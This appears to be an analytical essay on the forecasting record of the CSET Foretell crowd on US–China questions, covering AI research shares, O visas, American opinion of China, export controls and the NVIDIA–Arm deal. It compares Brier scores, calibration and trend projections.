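CSET meant the citation question to cover three years, but only 2021 has a result. An administrator voided the other two, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists the reason as "Dataset no longer available (for 2022 forward)". The notice doesn't name the dataset, but the most likely cause is that *OpenAlex* replaced Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers that was one of the question's three sources.

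Reliance on the same database seems to have kept INFER from resolving its question on papers in the top 10%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will a Chinese institution have the most AI research publications* (2022) relied on Microsoft Academic Graph figures published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. INFER opened the question in May 2022 and planned to resolve it when the OECD updated its figures. In December 2025 the page still listed it as suspended, with no outcome. INFER's "high impact" question, opened in September 2022, used another database, Scopus, and may have been a replacement.

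The co-author question for 2022 was also still unresolved in December 2025, more than three and a half years after it closed. The crowd's last forecast gave 40% to a figure of 18–20% and 14% to anything higher. By then the platform had already settled the 2021 question at 17% or less, so the crowd thought a rebound of at least one percentage point was more likely than not. Some forecasters had probably not updated their old forecasts. The data problems that left the question unresolved are unrelated to the crowd's skill, but they may have spared the crowd another bad score.

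More recent evidence suggests that China has moved ahead on most of these measures. Hung uses provisional data to put China's share of AI publications at nearly 36% in 2025, and finds that it now leads in high-impact papers as well. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports a share of 29% for 2024. Much of the gap between the two figures probably comes from different databases and definitions, since one year's growth is unlikely to explain it. According to Ling's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contribution of the top 50 institutions at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, and the United States for about 32%.

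### Visas for Chinese nationals

The crowd was furthest off on visas. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of O-1 visas will go to Chinese nationals* (2020) covers July to September 2020. The share was below 2%, an outcome the crowd had given a 12% chance, and the crowd's Brier score was 1.05. For fiscal year 2021, which ran from October 2020 to September 2021, CSET widened the question to all O visas, including those for assistants and families. The share was again below 2%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of O visas will go to Chinese nationals* (2020) shows that the crowd had given this outcome a 9% chance and a share of 3.5–5% a 40% chance, and that its Brier score was 1.11. The ranked scores for the two questions, 0.26 and 0.32, are close to the 0.30 for equal probabilities.

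The second miss is harder to excuse because the platform settled the mid-2020 question on 21 October 2020, more than four months before the fiscal 2021 question closed. Forecasters could have known that the share had already dropped below 2%. They seem to have relied on the annual figure instead. *Forecasting the Election’s Effect on “Extraordinary” Chinese Talent in the United States* (Page, 2020) gives 688 of 16,034 visas for fiscal 2020, or 4.3%, which is in the bin the crowd thought most likely. But fiscal 2020 began in October 2019, before the pandemic, so its early months kept the annual share up despite the collapse at the end.

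Page explains that CSET asked for a percentage in order to separate the effect of US–China tensions from that of the pandemic, which had helped to halve the total number of O visas. A percentage separates the two only if the pandemic held back applicants from every country equally. Fortune (2021) reported that student visas for mainland Chinese fell by 99%, to 808, in the six months to September 2020, while those for Indians fell by 88%. The ratio of Chinese to Indian student visas therefore fell to about a twelfth of its previous level. If O visas followed a similar pattern, the percentage reflected travel bans and closed consulates as much as US–China tensions.

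Shortly before the 2020 election, Page reported that the crowd expected a Chinese share of 3.5% if Trump won and 4.5% if Biden did. (A later CSET summary gives 5.5% for Biden, without explaining the difference.) The crowd thought there was a 68% chance of a share between 2.9% and 6.0% under Biden, and between 2.1% and 5.0% under Trump. The actual share was below both ranges.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Conditional on President Trump's re-election* (2020) records the Trump version of the question as void, so nobody can score the predicted difference between the candidates. Still, the crowd's forecast for the Biden version missed by at least 2.5 percentage points, more than twice the one-point effect it attributed to the election. Biden also took office nearly four months into the fiscal year, so his policies could have affected only part of it.

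### American views of China

Forecasters also expected Biden's election to soften American opinion of China. According to CSET's summary, they predicted that 74% of Americans would view China unfavourably in 2022 if Trump won and 68% if Biden won. The actual figure under Biden was 82%, according to the Pew Research Center (2022), whose annual survey was used to resolve the questions.

For 2021, the crowd gave 35% to the correct bin, 73–80%, and scored a respectable 0.56, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. residents will have an unfavorable view of China* (2020). Pew's figure was 76%. The forecast for 2022 closed in August 2021, more than five months after Pew's 2021 figure came out. Yet the crowd gave a 47% chance to a fall to 73% or less and only 14% to the correct bin, over 80%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It scored 0.99. Its ranked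 score was better, at 0.25 against 0.30 for equal probabilities, because the crowd's favourite bin was next to the correct one.

A change in Pew's method may account for part of the surprise. CSET described the survey as a telephone poll, and the platform's background text gave 66% unfavourable for March 2020. In its 2022 release, Pew reported that only 19% of Americans had a favourable view that same month, and it urged caution in comparing online and telephone results. Unless about 15% of people declined to answer, the unfavourable figures Pew published in 2022 are well above those in the older telephone series. Forecasts that extended the telephone series would then have been too low even if nobody had changed their mind. This would explain the error in the 2021 forecast better than the error in the 2022 one, since the 76% figure was public long before the later question closed.

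### Government decisions and the Arm deal

| Question | Closed | Forecasters | Probability given to the outcome | Brier score | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China adds Apple, Qualcomm, Cisco or Boeing to its unreliable entities list by 10 Aug 2020 | 11 Aug 2020 | 124 | No, 87% | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Either country leaves the trade truce by 31 Aug 2020 | 1 Sep 2020 | 145 | No, 88% | 0.03 | 0.50 |
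| US adds SMIC to the Entity List by 14 Oct 2020 | 15 Oct 2020 | 85 | No, 82% | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| China adds any US company to its list by 2 Nov 2020 | 28 Oct 2020 | 106 | No, 85% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Number of five top Chinese chipmakers under new US controls in 2021 | 1 Apr 2021 | 88 | Zero, 64% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| NVIDIA acquires Arm by 31 Mar 2022 | 17 Aug 2021 | 141 | No, 79% | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The crowd scored best on these six questions, largely because they were easy. Four asked whether something drastic would happen within about three months or less, and drastic events usually don't happen in so short a time. Someone who answered 5% to all five yes-or-no questions without reading them would have averaged 0.005, better than the crowd's 0.05.

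China and the United States had signed the trade truce in January 2020. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will either China or the United States withdraw from their January 2020* (2020) notes that the pandemic had slowed China's promised purchases and that Trump had threatened to pull out. The crowd sensibly doubted the threat and put the chance of a withdrawal at 12%.

China's unreliable entities list was a planned blacklist of foreign companies. In *Will the Chinese government add Apple, Qualcomm, Cisco, or Boeing* (2020), forecasters gave a 13% chance that any of the four companies would be on it by August. China published the rules for the list on 19 September. *Will China add a U.S. company to its Unreliable Entities List* (2020) then widened the question to every American company, but the forecast was barely higher, at 15%. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese leaders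 disagreed about using the list before the American election, which may have held the forecast down.

The result of the question on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, depended on its exact wording. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States add SMIC to the Entity List* (2020) records a final forecast of 18% that, by 14 October 2020, the US Commerce Department would add SMIC to its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds China's SMIC to the Entity List* (2020) confirms that the department listed the company on 18 December, nine weeks after the deadline. RANE's *The U.S. Deploys Its Export Blacklist Against China's Top Chipmaker* (2020) reported that licence applications would face a presumption of denial. The department had already restricted exports to SMIC in September, but it did so by a notice under its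 rules on military end users, which did not count towards the question, so a forecaster who correctly expected new restrictions that autumn could still have got the question wrong.

CSET closed that gap in December by asking how many of five other chipmakers would face new controls in 2021, counting a notice about military end users as well as a listing. An early-2021 copy of the site shows the crowd almost evenly split among zero, one, and two or more. By 1 April it had moved to 64% on zero, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020), and its score had improved from about 0.69 to 0.20. Ten weeks without new controls under the Biden administration may have moved forecasters toward zero, but nine months of the year remained and the outcome was still uncertain.

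The crowd showed similar foresight on NVIDIA's planned purchase of Arm, the British company whose designs are in 95% of chips designed in China. The deal needed approval in China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In early 2021 the crowd gave it a 46% chance of closing by March 2022. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will NVIDIA acquire Arm by March 31, 2022?* (2020) records a final forecast of 21% on 17 August 2021, nearly six months before the deal collapsed. By then forecasters had entered 466 forecasts, more than three per person, so many had evidently been updating as the regulators' reviews continued.

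## Whether the crowd was calibrated and beat trend projections

CSET ran its own test of the crowd in March 2021, when 16 metric questions had resolved. Michael Page's post, dated 23 March on CSET's blog, compared the crowd's mean forecasts with trend projections. The projections were made by exponential smoothing, which fits a trend and a seasonal pattern and gives recent data more weight. The crowd's errors were much smaller than the projections', including on all three questions about the United States and China.

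### CSET's test of 16 questions

CSET measured everything in trend departures so that it could compare dollars with visas and percentages:

Trend departure = (value − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

Its worked example is US–China goods trade in 2020. The projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion, which is $125 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval width gives a trend departure of −0.8. Actual trade was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5. The crowd's error is the difference between the two departures, 0.3, and the projection's error is 0.5. The projected value cancels out of the crowd's error, which equals its $50 billion miss divided by the interval width.

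| Metric | Actual trend departure | Crowd's trend departure | Projection error | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China goods trade | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share of O-1 visas going to Chinese nationals | −1.5 | −0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Unfavourable American views of China | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

On all three questions, the crowd correctly predicted the direction in which the outcome would depart from the trend projection. It overestimated the size of the departure on trade and underestimated it on visas and public opinion. Its average error was about half the projection's.

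The trade projection was easy to beat, however. Trade averaged $41.5 billion a month over the first eight months of 2020, and would have had to average about $76 billion for the rest of the year to reach the projected $635 billion. The projection evidently did not reflect the pandemic, which forecasters had already lived through for months. Extending the eight-month pace to the whole year gives $498 billion, an error of 0.41, which also beats the projection.

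The same applies to the largest wins among the 16. About half of the crowd's total advantage came from two questions that the pandemic had disrupted, on O-1 visas and the share of software engineering jobs that allowed remote work. Without those two, the crowd's mean error would still be lower, at about 0.24 against 0.40 for the trend projections.

CSET asked readers to treat the results with caution because the sample was small and the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions also stayed open during the period they measured, so forecasters might have used data from that period. For the questions where this seemed most likely, CSET recalculated the crowd's forecast as of an earlier date and found no material difference. That check addresses early data on the metric but not the crowd's advantage of knowing about the pandemic. CSET also promised to close future questions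 before the measured period began, but the four semiconductor questions it opened the next month stayed open until the end of 2022.

### Two versions of the results

CSET's post exists in two versions with different numbers. In the version on CSET's website, the mean errors are 0.34 for the crowd and 0.56 for the projection (0.55 further down the page). The crowd won on eight questions, lost on three and tied on five, counting a difference of less than 0.1 as a tie. In the version on the forecasting platform, the mean errors are 0.28 and 0.54, and the crowd won on nine questions, lost on two and tied on five.

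The versions differ over US Defense Department spending on AI. The first lists spending on research contracts and on grants among the crowd's biggest misses. The crowd expected both to be well above the projection, but both came in below it. The second version omits that passage. It puts contract spending 0.4 above the projection, close to the crowd's forecast of 0.5, and counts the question as a win for the crowd. Neither version explains the change.

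Late data probably explains this. A copy of the site from around the time of the post shows that CSET first put contract spending for July to December 2020 at $302.8 million. The crowd's mean forecast was $441 million, and CSET called the question the crowd's biggest miss to date. But RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020) shows that staff resolved the question on 26 April 2021, a month after the post, at $400–500 million, the range the crowd had considered most likely, with a probability of 35%.

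Contracts can take up to 90 days to appear in the federal procurement database, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2021). Contracts signed at the end of December might not have appeared until the end of March, about a week after CSET published its results. Revising this one figure to around $420 million would lower the sum of the 16 errors by about 1.0, enough to lower their mean by 0.06.

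The grants figure may have had a similar problem. The crowd's mean forecast was $94.6 million and the recorded value was $41.3 million, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021). An administrator later voided the follow-up question because "back-filled data" had undermined it. If later additions also raised the 2020 total, the crowd's error was smaller than these figures suggest.

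The revision strengthens CSET's case more than the small change in the averages suggests. If the crowd and the projection were equally good and the questions were independent, the crowd would beat the projection on at least eight of 11 untied questions about 11% of the time, and on at least nine about 3% of the time.

### Scores on questions that closed early

CSET's test came too early to include the poor forecasts of 2021. To test those, the calculations below pool the US–China questions from the two preceding sections that closed before the measured period was half over. Eleven questions clearly qualify. Ten have five bins, and the one about new controls on chipmakers has three options.

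| Question | Measured period elapsed at closing | Probability of favourite | Probability given to outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's trade-to-GDP ratio, first half of 2021 | 1 of 6 months | 53% | 22% | 0.93 |
| US–China goods trade, 2021 | 2 of 12 months | 36% | 10% | 1.05 |
| Chinese chip imports, 2021 | 2 of 12 months | 46% | 8% | 1.16 |
| Chinese SME imports, 2021 | 2 of 12 months | 38% | 13% | 1.05 |
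| US chip exports to China, first half of 2021 | 2 of 6 months | 34% | 11% | 1.02 |
| SME makers' revenue from China, 2021 | Under 4 of 12 months | 44% | 44% | 0.43 |
| US–China goods trade, 2022 | None | 56% | 30% | 0.81 |
| US AI papers with a Chinese co-author, 2021 | 3 of 12 months | 44% | 21% | 0.89 |
| O visas for Chinese nationals, fiscal 2021 | About 5 of 12 months | 40% | 9% | 1.11 |
| Unfavourable views of China, 2022 | None | 39% | 14% | 0.99 |
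| Chinese chipmakers under new controls, 2021 | 3 of 12 months | 64% | 64% | 0.20 |

On the ten five-bin questions, the crowd's mean Brier score is 0.94, clearly worse than the 0.80 for equal probabilities. On the ranked score, which gives credit for near misses, the crowd was roughly level with equal probabilities, averaging about 0.23 against 0.22. Using the less confident percentages that the site showed in early 2021 for three of the semiconductor questions improves the Brier score only to 0.91. The ten questions exclude the O-1 question for mid-2020 and the public-opinion question for 2021, because it is unclear whether they closed early enough. Adding both would give a mean Brier score of 0.92.

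A calibrated crowd would have done much better. If each bin occurred as often as the crowd's probabilities implied, the expected Brier score on a question would be:

Expected Brier score = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

For these ten questions, that formula gives an average of about 0.69. If its confidence had been justified, the crowd would easily have beaten a forecaster who spread probability evenly across the bins. Instead, it gave the correct bins an average probability of 18%, slightly less than the 20% that forecaster would have given them.

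The favourites also won less often than the crowd's probabilities implied. Their probabilities add up to 4.9 expected wins over all 11 questions, but only two won, on equipment makers' revenue and on chipmakers. If the questions were independent and the probabilities correct, there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer wins. Much of the error was in the highest and lowest bins, which contained five of the ten five-bin outcomes although the crowd had given them between 8% and 14% each.

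### How many separate results there are

The 6% figure overstates the evidence because the questions were not independent. Five of them measured trade during the same boom, and the crowd lost on all five for much the same reason.

The crowd was probably behind on the boom outside the US–China questions as well. Its median forecast for the combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft in the first half of 2021 was $557 billion, yet the five had already earned $631 billion in the second half of 2020. CSET noted at the time that their revenue seemed to be growing ahead of the crowd's predictions. (The second half includes the holiday season, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

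A simple correction is to count the five boom questions as one question with their average score. The mean Brier score then improves from 0.94 to 0.88, still worse than equal probabilities. The ranked score becomes about 0.20, slightly better than the 0.21 for equal probabilities. Counting the five favourites as one, with their average probability of 41%, gives 3.3 expected wins in seven. A well-calibrated crowd would get two or fewer about 28% of the time, so the result is compatible with good calibration.

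This correction may go a little too far, since the five questions did not move exactly together. But the six remaining questions are not fully independent of the boom or of each other. The pandemic affected visas as well as trade, and the surge that raised trade in 2021 was still going when the question on 2022 trade closed. The true strength of the evidence is somewhere between the two calculations, probably closer to the second. The crowd looks overconfident, but there are too few separate results to rule out bad luck.

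The equal-probability baseline puts 40% on the two end bins, which have no outer limit, so it does well in a year of surprises. It would have done much worse if the boom had been weaker and more outcomes had landed near the middle. A forecaster in early 2021 had no obvious reason to give "more than $380 billion" in chip imports the same chance as the range around the previous year's total.

### Beating a projection and losing to equal probabilities

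The crowd's forecast on the O-1 visa question for mid-2020 passed CSET's test but failed the Brier test. Its mean had roughly half the error of the trend projection, but the crowd gave only a 12% chance to the bin that contained the actual value and scored worse than a forecast giving every bin equal probability.

CSET's test measures how close the centre of the forecast was to the outcome. The Brier score also depends on how widely the crowd spread its probability. A crowd can move its central estimate in the right direction and still be too sure that the outcome will be close to that estimate. On visas, forecasters predicted the fall but badly underestimated its size.

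The two tests also cover largely different questions and years. CSET's test used forecasts made in 2020, when the crowd knew about a shock that the projection had missed. By early 2021, the main problem was that the crowd had not absorbed recent data. CSET's post includes no projections for the 2021 questions, but the previous year's value can serve as an even simpler baseline. Repeating the 2020 total for US–China trade would have missed the 2021 total by $97 billion, while the crowd's mean forecast missed it by $133 billion. The 2020 total would also have been the better forecast for Chinese chip imports, though it was only just becoming available when that question closed. CSET's 2020 result therefore may not hold for 2021.

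The crowd forecast some steadier series very accurately. According to CSET, its mean forecast for the number of AI papers on arXiv from July to September 2020 was 10,793, and the actual number was 10,808. Some of the 16 questions had little to do with shocks, and on those the crowd could slightly beat the trend projection.

### Yes-or-no questions

The crowd's forecasts on the five yes-or-no questions from the preceding section look well calibrated at first. The crowd gave each question's dramatic event a 12% to 21% chance, so the expected number of events was 0.8, and none happened. If the probabilities were right and the questions were independent, there was a 42% chance that none would happen.

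But three of the five closed within about a day of their deadlines, when forecasters should have been nearly certain that nothing would happen. The crowd was right to favour no, but it still gave the three events chances of 12% to 18%. People who had forecast weeks earlier had probably not come back to lower their numbers.

A fourth question, on whether China would add any American company to its unreliable entities list, closed five days before its deadline. Only the question on NVIDIA's purchase of Arm closed months early, and one result is not enough to judge whether 21% was the right probability.

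Foretell later introduced rolling questions, which could give a better test. One asked whether China would seize a Taiwanese-occupied feature in the South China Sea within the next six months. The platform scored these forecasts in monthly rounds, according to one forecaster's history in the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive. Repeating the question with a six-month horizon avoids the problem of old forecasts staying in the average as a deadline approaches. But the rounds overlap, so twelve of them would be far from twelve independent tests.

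### Accuracy across the whole platform

Neither CSET nor its successors appear to have published an overall accuracy or calibration figure for the crowd. The front page of the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive gives no average score, and the leaderboards show forecasters' scores only relative to the crowd's.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative reported that its 50 Pro Forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, consistently beat the crowd in 2024. This is good evidence that forecasting skill lasts and that weighting everyone equally wastes some of it. It isn't evidence about calibration, because a group can beat an overconfident crowd and still be overconfident. The 2024 crowd was also much larger and more active than the few dozen people who answered most of Foretell's trade questions.

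Academic work on pooled data doesn't isolate Foretell's US–China forecasts either. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, by Zou, Xiao and colleagues, plots how often events happened against the probabilities crowds gave them, using resolved true-or-false questions from Autocast, a dataset they built to test language models. The plot combines crowds from several forecasting sites and leaves out questions with numerical bins, on which Foretell's US–China forecasts did worst.

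### Experts and the crowd on Chinese lithography

RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* compares a later crowd's forecasts with expert forecasts on a closely related subject, China's ability to make lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The experts used the Delphi method, in which panelists give estimates and revise them after seeing the group's answers.

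The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its crowd whether a Chinese organisation would produce, before 1 January 2026, a deep-ultraviolet immersion machine able to process at least 140 wafers an hour. It also asked whether a Chinese organisation would produce, by 1 January 2030, an extreme-ultraviolet machine able to process at least 90 wafers an hour. Extreme-ultraviolet machines print finer patterns and are harder to build. The crowd could forecast until 30 November 2024. RAND decided in advance not to score the questions on the platform because of the long horizon.

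ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a summary of the RAND report, reports that the expert panel was slightly more accurate and that both groups identified similar factors. The summary dates the report to 7 May 2026, when only the first deadline had passed, so the comparison of accuracy rests on one outcome unless China had already met the 2030 threshold. With one outcome, the group that leaned further towards the right answer scores better, even if the other group's probability was more reasonable. Experts might well be better at forecasting Chinese lithography, but finding out would take many more resolved questions.
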